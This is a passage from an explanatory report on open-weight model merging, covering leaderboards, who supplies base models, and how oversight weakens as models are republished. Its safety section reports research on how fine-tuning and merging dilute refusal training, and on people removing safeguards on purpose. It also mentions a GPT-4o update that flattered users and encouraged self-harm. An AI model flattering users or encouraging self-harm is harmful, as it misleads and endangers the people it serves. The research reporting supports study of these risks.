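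Ng returned to the method in 2026 with a newer and smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, and a more powerful machine with two Nvidia Grace Hopper processors. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* describes a search that covered single blocks, combinations of blocks and individual layers repeated up to eight times. Ng then retested the 397 most promising versions on 120 arithmetic problems and 139 emotional scenarios.

Repeating one layer gave most of the benefit. It raised the emotional score by 9.5 points out of 100 and the arithmetic score by 1.8, and made the model only 1.6% larger. Repeating eight layers raised the scores by 10.1 and 2.8. In the original search, repeating an eleven-layer block had seemed to add 9 points in emotional understanding and 12 in arithmetic, but that version did not make Ng's final list of the best versions for their size. Part of its apparent gain probably came from luck on a 16-question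 test or from the different mix of questions.

The method therefore works on at least one newer model. But the final tests used the same kinds of questions as the search, so they are weaker evidence of general improvement than RYS-XLarge's leaderboard results.

### Chatbot Arena

When Hugging Face closed its leaderboard, burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena, a voting site also known as LMArena, as the first place to look for the best model. Its visitors keep writing new prompts, so a model can't inherit a fixed set of answers. A developer can still tune a model to voters' tastes, or enter many versions and publish only the one that does best.

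*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these practices favoured large developers. The study examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best variant inflates the score. For example, if 27 equally good variants each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

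LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputes how much this matters. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that new votes soon correct a lucky score, and estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that any developer may test variants if there is capacity, and that large companies test more because they make more models. LMArena also promised to mark scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once.

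Fresh votes remove luck, but developers still gain an advantage by finding a variant that voters really do prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models. However, the version voters prefer may not be the one people can download. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

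The two sides also disagree about who benefits from the data that voters provide. Singh and colleagues give about 9% of the total to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, or 38.6% together. LMArena says the paper gives open models 8.8% when the true figure is 40.9%, but that leaves out the paper's share for open-weight models. The two totals are close, and both leave closed models with around 60%.

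When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment suggests that the data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show how much the data would raise a model's score on the Arena itself.

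Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models without telling the models' developers, and that 64% of those models were open-weight or open-source. LMArena said it would label retired models clearly. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the paper discloses this.

Both leaderboards favored people who could test many versions of a model and keep the best. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, hobbyists could do this too, because merging took little compute and Hugging Face paid for the tests. On the Arena, large developers have done most of this repeated testing and selection.

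### Where community models can compete now

The other rankings that burtenshaw recommended cover image-reading models, AI agents and models that grade other models' answers. A developer of a small Mistral derivative replied angrily that the alternatives listed only the big providers' models, and that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their work.

Hugging Face has since launched Community Evals. Dominguez explains in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* that the datasets behind popular tests can now host their own leaderboards, which collect results automatically from models' pages. A merge can appear on them like any other model, but Hugging Face no longer tests every entry itself. According to SoftwareSeni's *How Hugging Face Community Evals Are Replacing Black-Box Leaderboards*, most scores come from a model's maker or other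 users, and relatively few have been verified so far.

Volunteers run other rankings, which Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* lists as a separate category. One is the Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard. In a 2024 discussion titled *Is it just me*, its maintainer said they had no time to test hundreds of fine-tunes but offered to test individual ones people recommended. Chatbot Arena is open to any developer in principle, as long as the leaderboard has room.

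Small teams can therefore still get a merge ranked, but they usually have to test it themselves or persuade someone else to. Ng could search for a better model with 16-question tests, but needed Hugging Face's cluster to find out whether the improvement was real.

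## Who supplies the models that others reuse?

David Noel Ng could not have built RYS-XLarge without Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. Every merge similarly depends on whoever pretrained the base model that its parents share. On Hugging Face, companies' share of downloads fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025, yet by early 2026 Alibaba alone supplied the base for more than two-thirds of new derivatives of the main language models. These figures can both be right because they cover different kinds of model and were calculated with different rules for crediting derivatives.

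### Two measures of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each supplier's share of the market and add up the results:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of all downloads. The index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. It would be 0.10 for ten developers with equal shares and 1 for a monopoly. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of developers with equal shares that would produce the same index, about 2.6 in the three-developer example.

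The Gini coefficient measures inequality between suppliers. It runs from 0, if all shares are equal, to almost 1, if one of many suppliers has everything. For n suppliers whose shares add up to 1, the formula is:

Gini = (sum of the differences between every pair of shares) / n

The three developers' shares differ by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so their Gini coefficient is 0.6 / 3, or 0.2.

Adding 97 developers whose models nobody downloads would leave the index at 0.38 but raise the Gini coefficient to 0.98. Hugging Face has many such developers. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the company's summer 2026 report, 85.6% of its models have under 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. The Gini coefficient would therefore be high whoever supplied the popular models. The index is more useful for judging whether small teams depend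 on a few suppliers.

### Downloads of every kind of model

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine researchers work for Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs. The data covers chat models as well as models that generate images, recognise speech or classify text.

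The download counts are meant to resemble actual use. They include at most one download per user, per model, per day, and exclude models with fewer than 200 downloads. Most comparisons also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. For example, the program vLLM downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its automatic tests.

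Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. In 2021 the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, was around 0.3 for downloads grouped by developer and 0.6 for downloads grouped by country. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an image model that hobbyists soon began merging, thousands of people published adapters and fine-tunes for it, and developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than 50%. Concentration fell until 2024 but rose again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

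Longpre and colleagues also hired annotators to label the most popular models by hand. The sample combined the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models that account for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes this 49.6% to the top 200 models, but in the paper it is the share for all 2,875.) The table shows what kinds of accounts published the downloaded models.

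| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Almost all of the share that companies lost went to individuals and volunteer groups. University groups gained none of it, although their lack of computing power is a large part of the case for merging.

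Companies can have a smaller share of downloads without supplying fewer of the base models, because if an individual fine-tunes Llama and publishes the result, its downloads count as the individual's. Longpre and colleagues therefore repeated part of the analysis, crediting each derivative's downloads to the developer of its original base. Developers outside the top 20 still had more than half of the downloads.

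That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers traced the ancestry of only the 2,875 popular models. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that a model was credited to its own maker if its parent was undocumented or no longer public. Some developers that appear independent may therefore be building on Llama or Qwen without having recorded it.

For a merge, the researchers traced only the first parent listed. This usually leads to the right base model, since the parents of an ordinary merge share a base model. However, the makers of the other parents get no credit, and a merge whose first listed parent had been deleted would count as original work.

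### Repackagers

Many people download a copy of a model that someone else has quantized or converted for a particular program, rather than the original from the developer who trained it. Longpre and colleagues call the publishers of these copies intermediaries, and found that three of them (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen.

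Counting repackagers as suppliers makes the market look less concentrated than it is. The shares of the ten largest accounts that year give a concentration index of about 0.05, equivalent to about twenty suppliers of equal size. But lmstudio-community publishes other developers' models. If they were all Qwen models, crediting Qwen for them would raise its share from 4.6% to 21%. Qwen's true share is presumably much lower than 21%, because the account repackages models from several developers.

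Longpre and colleagues compare repackagers to cloud providers and say that they shape which models ordinary users can run. Repackagers widen access, since laptop owners often can't use the original files. But they have little power over users, because anyone with the original weights can quantize a model, which takes far less computation than training one. If lmstudio-community closed, other volunteers could replace its copies within days, but nobody could quickly replace the developers who pretrained the models.

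Repackaging also makes it harder to see how many people use a merge. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a set of models made by evolutionary merging and adds up their downloads as of April 2026:

| Where people got the models | Downloads |
|---|---|
| The makers' own pages | about 33,000 |
| Copies by the repackager bartowski | about 45,700 |
| Copies by mradermacher and others | about 17,900 |

Only a third of the downloads appear under the makers' names. The total is more than 96,000, and the paper exaggerates in calling this comparable to the adoption of reasoning models from major laboratories. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model similar in size to the larger Darwin models, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, about 250 times as many, although it had been available since January 2025.

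### Merged models' share of downloads

Merges may have made up around 30% of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but they account for a far smaller share of popular downloads. In the hand-labelled sample, Longpre and colleagues put merged models at 3.8% of downloads in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of quantized models grew from 1.1% to 12.2%.

The sample includes a merge only if it was among the 200 most downloaded models in at least one week. A thousand merges with a few hundred downloads each would leave no trace. Models outside the sample account for about half of all downloads, and nobody has measured how many of those are merges. If merges made up 5% of that half, their overall share in 2025 would be about 3%, more than twice the published figure:

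0.496 × 1.3% + 0.504 × 5% ≈ 3.2%

The labelling rules probably lower the figure further. The annotators recorded only the last step in making a derivative, so a quantized copy of a merge counts as quantization. If other merges are downloaded the way the Darwin models are, most of their downloads are of copies that the annotators would not have labelled as merges. The annotators also worked from model cards and papers, and may have missed the checkpoint averaging used to make models such as Llama 3.

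Language-model merging may not have declined, despite the fall since 2023. The mergekit software appeared only in August 2023, and image generators made up 27.9% of sampled downloads that year, compared with 11.0% for text generators. A few popular Stable Diffusion merges could explain much of the 3.8%. The number of merge downloads can also grow while their share shrinks, if total downloads are rising quickly. Still, even several times 1.3% would be a small part of downloads, so merging can't explain much of the shift from companies to individuals.

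### Which language models people build on

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) studied a much narrower set of about 1,500 language models, chosen because developers build on them. They left out image generators and the small text-sorting models that dominate Hugging Face's raw counts. They also counted new derivatives each month, using the tag in which a maker declares a model's base. This count included only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded copies that had only been converted to run on home computers.

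By this measure three companies have led in turn:

| Month | Leading supplier | Share of new derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral AI | 57% |
| August 2024 | Meta (Llama) | 44% |
| February 2026 | Alibaba (Qwen) | 69% |

Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024. By February 2026, Meta's share had fallen to 11%, and all European developers together, including Mistral AI, had 4%. Qwen's and Meta's shares alone give a concentration index of 0.49, about the same as that of a market with two equal suppliers.

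Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, and its lead is greatest among the small ones. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44% of the downloads in that group. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion weights, with 47% of downloads.

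This matters for merging because small models are the ones a team can fine-tune, test and merge on its own hardware. Several suppliers offer very large models, but a university group would struggle to run a MERGE³ search on any of them. Among the models small enough for its hardware, the group will probably find more fine-tunes of Qwen than of any other model family.

### Why the figures differ

Qwen's share ranges from under 5% to almost 70%, depending on what the researchers counted:

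| What the researchers counted | Period | Qwen's share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of new models of every kind, credited to the account that published them (Longpre and colleagues) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 4.6% |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 46% |
| New derivatives of those language models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 69% |

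Much of the difference comes from the kinds of model included. Text generators made up only 20.3% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues sampled in 2025, so even a company that supplied all of them would have had only a fifth of the total. Repackaged copies also lower Qwen's share in the first row, because their downloads count toward other accounts. The figures also cover different periods, and Qwen was growing fast.

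The two teams define a download differently. Lambert and Brand mostly count every request for a model's files, including repeated requests from the same user, after filtering out anomalous spikes in the earlier data. They recorded about 2 billion downloads of 1,500 models in 28 months, while Longpre and colleagues recorded only slightly more for 851,000 models in over five years.

Estimates of China's share vary for similar reasons. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% of recent downloads, just ahead of the United States at 15.8%. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, put it at more than 45% for recently published top models. But Longpre and colleagues did not assign a country to individual users or international online groups, which together had 57.6% of downloads. Without those accounts, China's share rises to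 about 40%, close to the other estimate.

For a small team that wants to merge models, counting new derivatives is a better way to judge supply than counting downloads, because it shows which base models other people are improving. Downloads credited to each account better reflect access, including how often people rely on repackagers to make a model usable.

### Counts from later in 2026

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as Constellation Research quotes it, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. By late November, Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

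These totals include every derivative ever published, so they change more slowly than the monthly shares. Google's total was more than half of Qwen's, even though Lambert and Brand found that Google received only about 10% of new derivatives in the year to March 2026. The totals may also understate Qwen's influence, because the third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of models, many of them based on Qwen.

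Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. According to 华尔街见闻, the number of public models on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the same period, or by about 2,500 a day. Declared Qwen derivatives therefore made up only about 8% of the growth. The site is adding models of many kinds from many sources, while new work on the main language models is concentrated on one family.

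Alibaba reports higher figures than Hugging Face does. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company claims more than 300,000 derivatives, twice Hugging Face's count that month, and more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, according to *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Alibaba may be including other sites or counting derivatives more loosely. Even the lower download figure is almost five times Google's 418 million and nine times Meta's 227 million.

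Large American companies now build on Chinese models too. Most of the American open-weight models with more than 100 billion weights published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new repositories, many of them containing models adapted to their own chips. A few models of that size were American originals, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, and Trinity-Large from Arcee AI, the owner of mergekit. If even companies with this much computing power start from someone else's base model, there are fewer independent suppliers than companies publishing large models.

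### What downloads cannot show

Download counts don't show how much a model is used, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automatic test can download it every day. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to models hosted by various companies. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the text handled by the leading open-weight models there. Models from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi processed 27.2%, and almost all of Xiaomi's share came from a model released the month before. Both companies have far fewer downloads than Qwen. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, but the comparison suggests that people often build on different models from the ones they pay to run.

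*Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 57,414 models on Hugging Face, or 2.24%, were linked to an application hosted on the site. The most-linked tenth of those models had 79.8% of the links. These figures suggest that most published derivatives never become part of anything other people can try. They don't measure total use, though, because a model can be useful without a public demonstration.

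Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, but Hugging Face's figures a year later implied only about 430,000. Lifetime downloads can't fall, and half of these models are unlikely to have disappeared, so the two counts probably used different methods. Comparisons within one dataset are therefore safer than comparisons between datasets.

Hugging Face's records also exclude downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese repository ModelScope, and merges that people keep on their own computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* omits models that their makers later deleted or made private. This omission may affect merges more than most models, because many merges descended from parents that had already disappeared.

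### Whether a lead lasts

Because models generally need a shared base to be merged, a base that already has many derivatives could attract still more. Rai describes a similar cycle for Qwen. The growth of Qwen's share to 69% is consistent with a strong cycle, but it has other explanations. Alibaba has published more than 460 models, including small ones that run on ordinary hardware, and promotes them through its cloud business. None of the download studies separates these causes, and the low share of merges suggests that merging is a minor one.

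Mistral AI's history is evidence against a strong cycle in which a base model's existing derivatives attract more. It supplied the base for most new derivatives in late 2023, just as mergekit was becoming popular. The many compatible models gave people who wanted to merge a good reason to stay with Mistral-7B. Yet Meta overtook Mistral AI within a year, and Qwen then overtook Meta, so a large stock of compatible derivatives evidently didn't make up for an older base.

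Qwen's derivatives are also less useful to any one team than the total suggests, because only some of them can be merged with each other. A fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, can't normally be merged with a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B. The 170,000 derivatives average about 370 for each of the 460 Qwen models, though the popular bases have many more, and some of the 460 are versions of one another that can still be merged.

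Most existing fine-tunes also become poor merge partners when a new generation of models comes out. Crisostomi notes that old fine-tunes moved to a new release still do worse than fresh ones. When Alibaba publishes a new base model, a team that wants to use it therefore has to wait for new fine-tunes or make its own, and switching to another supplier would take much the same work. Alibaba's past derivatives thus protect its position least when it releases a new base, and the same weakness may explain why earlier leaders lost their positions so quickly.

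## What happens to oversight when models are merged and republished?

When a company finds a flaw in a model it hosts, it can correct the model for every user at once. A developer that has published the weights can only release a better version and ask people to switch, and it has no list of who those people are. Merging makes this harder, because a merged model has several parents and its maker may not know what went into any of them. But outsiders can examine published weights far more closely than a hosted model, so they may find flaws that the developer missed.

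### Hosted models and published weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same flaw in that model, OpenAI could not have taken the copies back.

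The table builds on a list of powers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) and adds a column for derivatives.

| What the original developer can do | Hosted model | Published weights | Other people's derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Yes, through its own servers | No | No |
| Cut off an abusive user | Yes | No | No |
| Correct a flaw | Yes, for everyone at once | Only for people who download the new version | No, each maker has to do it |
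| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only the official download | No, but it can ask the hosting site to act |

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model's page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not find another copy. Removal doesn't affect copies people already have, and derivatives stay online unless the site removes them too.

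Companies that host models also have limited oversight of how they are used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a host sees little of what its customers finally do with the answers, and that customers have overridden safeguards through companies' own fine-tuning services. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. It suggests that open-weight developers can recover some visibility by, for example, monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and studying how people abuse comparable hosted models.

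A developer can also delay publishing the weights. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing safety testing. The delay gave Z.AI time to find and correct flaws while it still controlled every copy.

### Following one flaw through three derivatives

Suppose testers discover that a base model confuses two drugs with similar names. By then, a start-up has fine-tuned the model on medical conversations, a hobbyist has averaged the start-up's model with a Japanese derivative of the same base, and a repackager has quantized the merged model to run on laptops.

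Averaging dilutes what the fine-tunes added, but it doesn't dilute the base. With T₁ and T₂ as the task vectors of the medical and Japanese models:

merge = (B + T₁)/2 + (B + T₂)/2 = B + T₁/2 + T₂/2

The merge still contains all of B, including the part that confuses the drugs. If the start-up's training happened to correct that confusion, the correction was part of T₁, and the merge contains only half of the correction.

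| Copy | Who can correct it | Who would have to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its developer | The testers |
| Medical fine-tune | The start-up | The base model's developer |
| Merge | The hobbyist | The makers of both parents, or the base model's developer |
| Quantized merge | The repackager | The hobbyist |

Anyone running a copy would then have to download the corrected version. If half the makers at each of the three steps after the base model acted on the warning, only one in eight such chains would end in a corrected laptop version.

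A merge can also end up with part of a correction. Suppose the developer's fix changes the base weights by P, and the start-up adds P to its medical model but the maker of the Japanese model doesn't. If the hobbyist repeats the merge, the result is:

new merge = old merge + P/2

Half the change may not stop the model from confusing the drugs, and the hobbyist may believe the problem is solved because one parent model's page describes the fix.

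An organisation that reuses someone else's model could repair its own copy instead of waiting for a fix. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a choice between deploying, blocking and patching a model, usually without knowing fully how it was made. The paper proposes a safety patch that needs no training and works on models that have already been fine-tuned. But the organisation would first have to know that its copy has a problem.

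Software companies deal with similar problems through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and publishes the details after the supplier has had time to fix it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains that this practice is difficult to apply to AI because many flaws affect several models or providers and reporting systems are fragmented. The testers in the example would need to reach five separate makers, some perhaps known only by a username. Public disclosure would reach more of the people running copies, but it would also inform attackers of any flaw they could use.

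### Model cards and family trees

A developer can find derivatives of its model mainly through the tag in which a derivative's maker names the parent model. Hugging Face neither requires nor checks this tag. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. Some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations.

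They also found that about 67% of models had a model card. Models in family trees almost always had a card, though some cards contained only a few characters. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's, or some 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

A short model card can be adequate, since the maker of a small fine-tune can refer readers to the parent model's card for the rest. After several generations, though, a reader may have to follow a long series of links to learn what data went into a model, and a single deleted page can make that impossible.

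Laufer and colleagues give no count of merges, saying only that they are "considerably more rare" than other kinds of derivative. They left merges out when comparing related models, and used only the first parent each merge listed when measuring the depth of the trees. Such a tree would not show the source of a flaw inherited from the second parent. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site could join into one connected network.

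Licences also change when models are republished. Laufer and colleagues compared the declared licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15%, or about 48,000 pairs, differed. Most changes went from restrictive licences, such as those Google and Meta wrote for Gemma and Llama, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. If 15% of licences changed at every generation, independently of earlier changes, 56% of lines of descent would have at least one change after five generations.

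These changes matter for oversight because a licence is one of the few ways a developer can influence how strangers use its model. Gemma's licence lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Someone who downloads a Gemma derivative labelled "MIT" may never learn of those restrictions, whether or not they are legally binding. Laufer and colleagues think the wish for openness outweighs developers' fear of enforcement. Carelessness could also explain some of the changes, because model makers fill in the licence field themselves.

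### How many makers describe risks

A model card may contain no safety information. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a study by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues presented at a 2025 AI ethics conference, examined 456,545 models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024 and ready to use. Only 15.9% had any documented evaluation, and 2.2% had documented risks or limitations. The researchers excluded placeholder text such as "More information needed", which earlier counts had included.

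They then looked at 789 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard whose makers had released enough information to count as open source. About 8.7% of these came with a description of risks, a higher rate than on the site as a whole. But higher-scoring models were less likely to have one. After adjusting for size, popularity and other factors, a score one standard deviation higher went with 53% lower odds of having a description of risks, which would reduce a rate of 8.7% to about 4%.

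Chakraborti and colleagues' result is a reason to worry about merges, since hobbyists often chose parent models by their leaderboard scores. If it holds more widely, the models people most wanted to merge were the least likely to come with a warning. But the result doesn't prove that competition made people careless, and few merges could have qualified for the sample, because it included only models with published training data.

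Lack of staff probably explains part of the missing risk descriptions. Individuals contributed almost 88% of the ready-to-use models, and larger teams described risks more often. One person can make a merge in an afternoon, but a proper risk assessment may need several kinds of expertise, and merging does not reduce that work.

### What merging does to safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so a merge can dilute it like any other skill. Fine-tuning can weaken it even before a merge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested this on small models from Meta and Mistral AI, using two ordinary sets of instructions and answers with about 14,600 examples each. Neither set contained questions about safety, but the fine-tuning still made the models less safe.

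Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues warned in 2024 that merging a misaligned model with well-behaved ones could make the result unsafe. When they tested several popular merging methods, the merged models took on bad behaviour along with expertise. To counter this, they treated safety as one more skill to preserve, generating example safety questions and using them when choosing the merge settings.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied a merge of two safety-trained models. They fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemma-3-1B to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. They then merged the two copies in equal parts.

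| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged with TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged with DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept most of the ability to refuse but lost nearly all the ability to grade. The two task vectors hardly conflicted in direction, but the refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer. TIES keeps the largest changes, so it mostly kept the refusal changes.

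The loss may be less complete than it looks. The original Gemma scored 0.3%, while random guessing among four grades would get roughly a quarter of the answers right, so Gemma probably failed to answer in the required form. Some merged models may have the same problem, recognising harm but no longer reporting it as a grade.

The refusing model had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading model on 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusing model's training set to 9,000 examples, plain averaging still scored only 10.5% on grading. The combination of DARE and TIES now preserved more of the grading ability (20.0%) but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The experiment used one pair of very small models, and merging them in unequal proportions might have worked better. Even so, a hobbyist who tested only refusals on the original merges would have concluded that the safety training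 had survived.

People sometimes merge a chat model with its own base model, for example to make its confidence match its accuracy more closely. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested how this affects safety, using models from Google and Alibaba. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because the base model is already public and the merged model is at least as safe.

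The argument is reasonable when applied to someone who wants to do harm, since that person could use the base model directly. It is weaker for someone who downloads the merge expecting it to behave like the chat model. It also doesn't cover merges with a third model that has learned something harmful. People also remove safeguards on purpose, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of published text models made this way.

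Merging can also repair safety training. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025), start with a specialist model and a safety-trained model from the same base, and mix their task vectors:

M = B + (1 − t) × T(specialist) + t × T(safety)

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) propose *SafeMERGE*, a method that compares a fine-tuned model with a safety-trained one layer by layer and merges the two only in layers where fine-tuning has moved away from the safe direction. They report that it preserved both safety and performance on tasks such as school mathematics in two models with seven billion weights each.

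These repairs require few resources, because most developers publish a safety-trained chat version of their base model that anyone can use as the second parent in a merge. But somebody has to apply them to each derivative and test the result.

Protections built into a base model carry over to its derivatives automatically. Developers can remove dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues conclude that this can work well for whole fields of technical knowledge, but not for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Because a merged model contains the whole base model, it inherits the base model's gaps in knowledge unless one of its parent models has learned the missing material. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone provides in its input.

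### Recovering lineage from the weights

If a model's records are missing or wrong, its weights can sometimes show where it came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent. Some of these have no parent, but the tags don't show which ones.

Their free tool samples a model's weights at fixed positions. In about two minutes, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights, instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that a model and its fine-tuned version look almost the same at those positions. A heavily quantized copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, on a scale where 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction. An unrelated model with the same dimensions scored 0.003.

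The tool can also estimate the proportions in a merge, because most merging methods add up the parents' changes:

merged change = a × first parent's change + b × second parent's change

Suppose the first parent's changes at two positions are +0.4 and 0, the second parent's are −0.1 and +0.2, and the merged model's are +0.15 and +0.1. The second position gives the second parent's proportion, b = 0.5, and the first position then gives the first parent's, a = 0.5. The tool does the same calculation with hundreds of thousands of positions and finds the proportions that fit best overall.

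Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on Monarch-7B, a merge of three models from the Beagle family, which had been part of the leaderboard's contamination dispute. The published recipe gave the parents weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still could not confirm that Monarch was a merge, because two of the parents were too similar and DARE had added random noise.

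In a separate test, the tool named the right base for all 13 models whose makers had documented their origins, and it found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as about 80% and the true rate of false matches as high as about 3%. Hugging Face was gaining about 2,500 models a day in 2026, so even a 1% false-match rate would produce about 25 false matches a day if the tool compared each new model with just one unrelated candidate.

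The tool is much weaker at detecting merges than at analysing them. Its automatic scan reports a likely merge only when it finds ancestors in two different model families, but ordinary merging works only within one family. It therefore placed AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch, in the right family without detecting any merge in its ancestry. A user who suspects a merge has to supply a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent off the list, the tool assigned a grandparent a share of 44%.

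A deleted parent can't be on the list unless somebody sampled it before it was deleted. Each sample is about 1.5 megabytes, so samples of three million models would need roughly 4.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A repository could sample every model on upload and keep the sample after the model is deleted.

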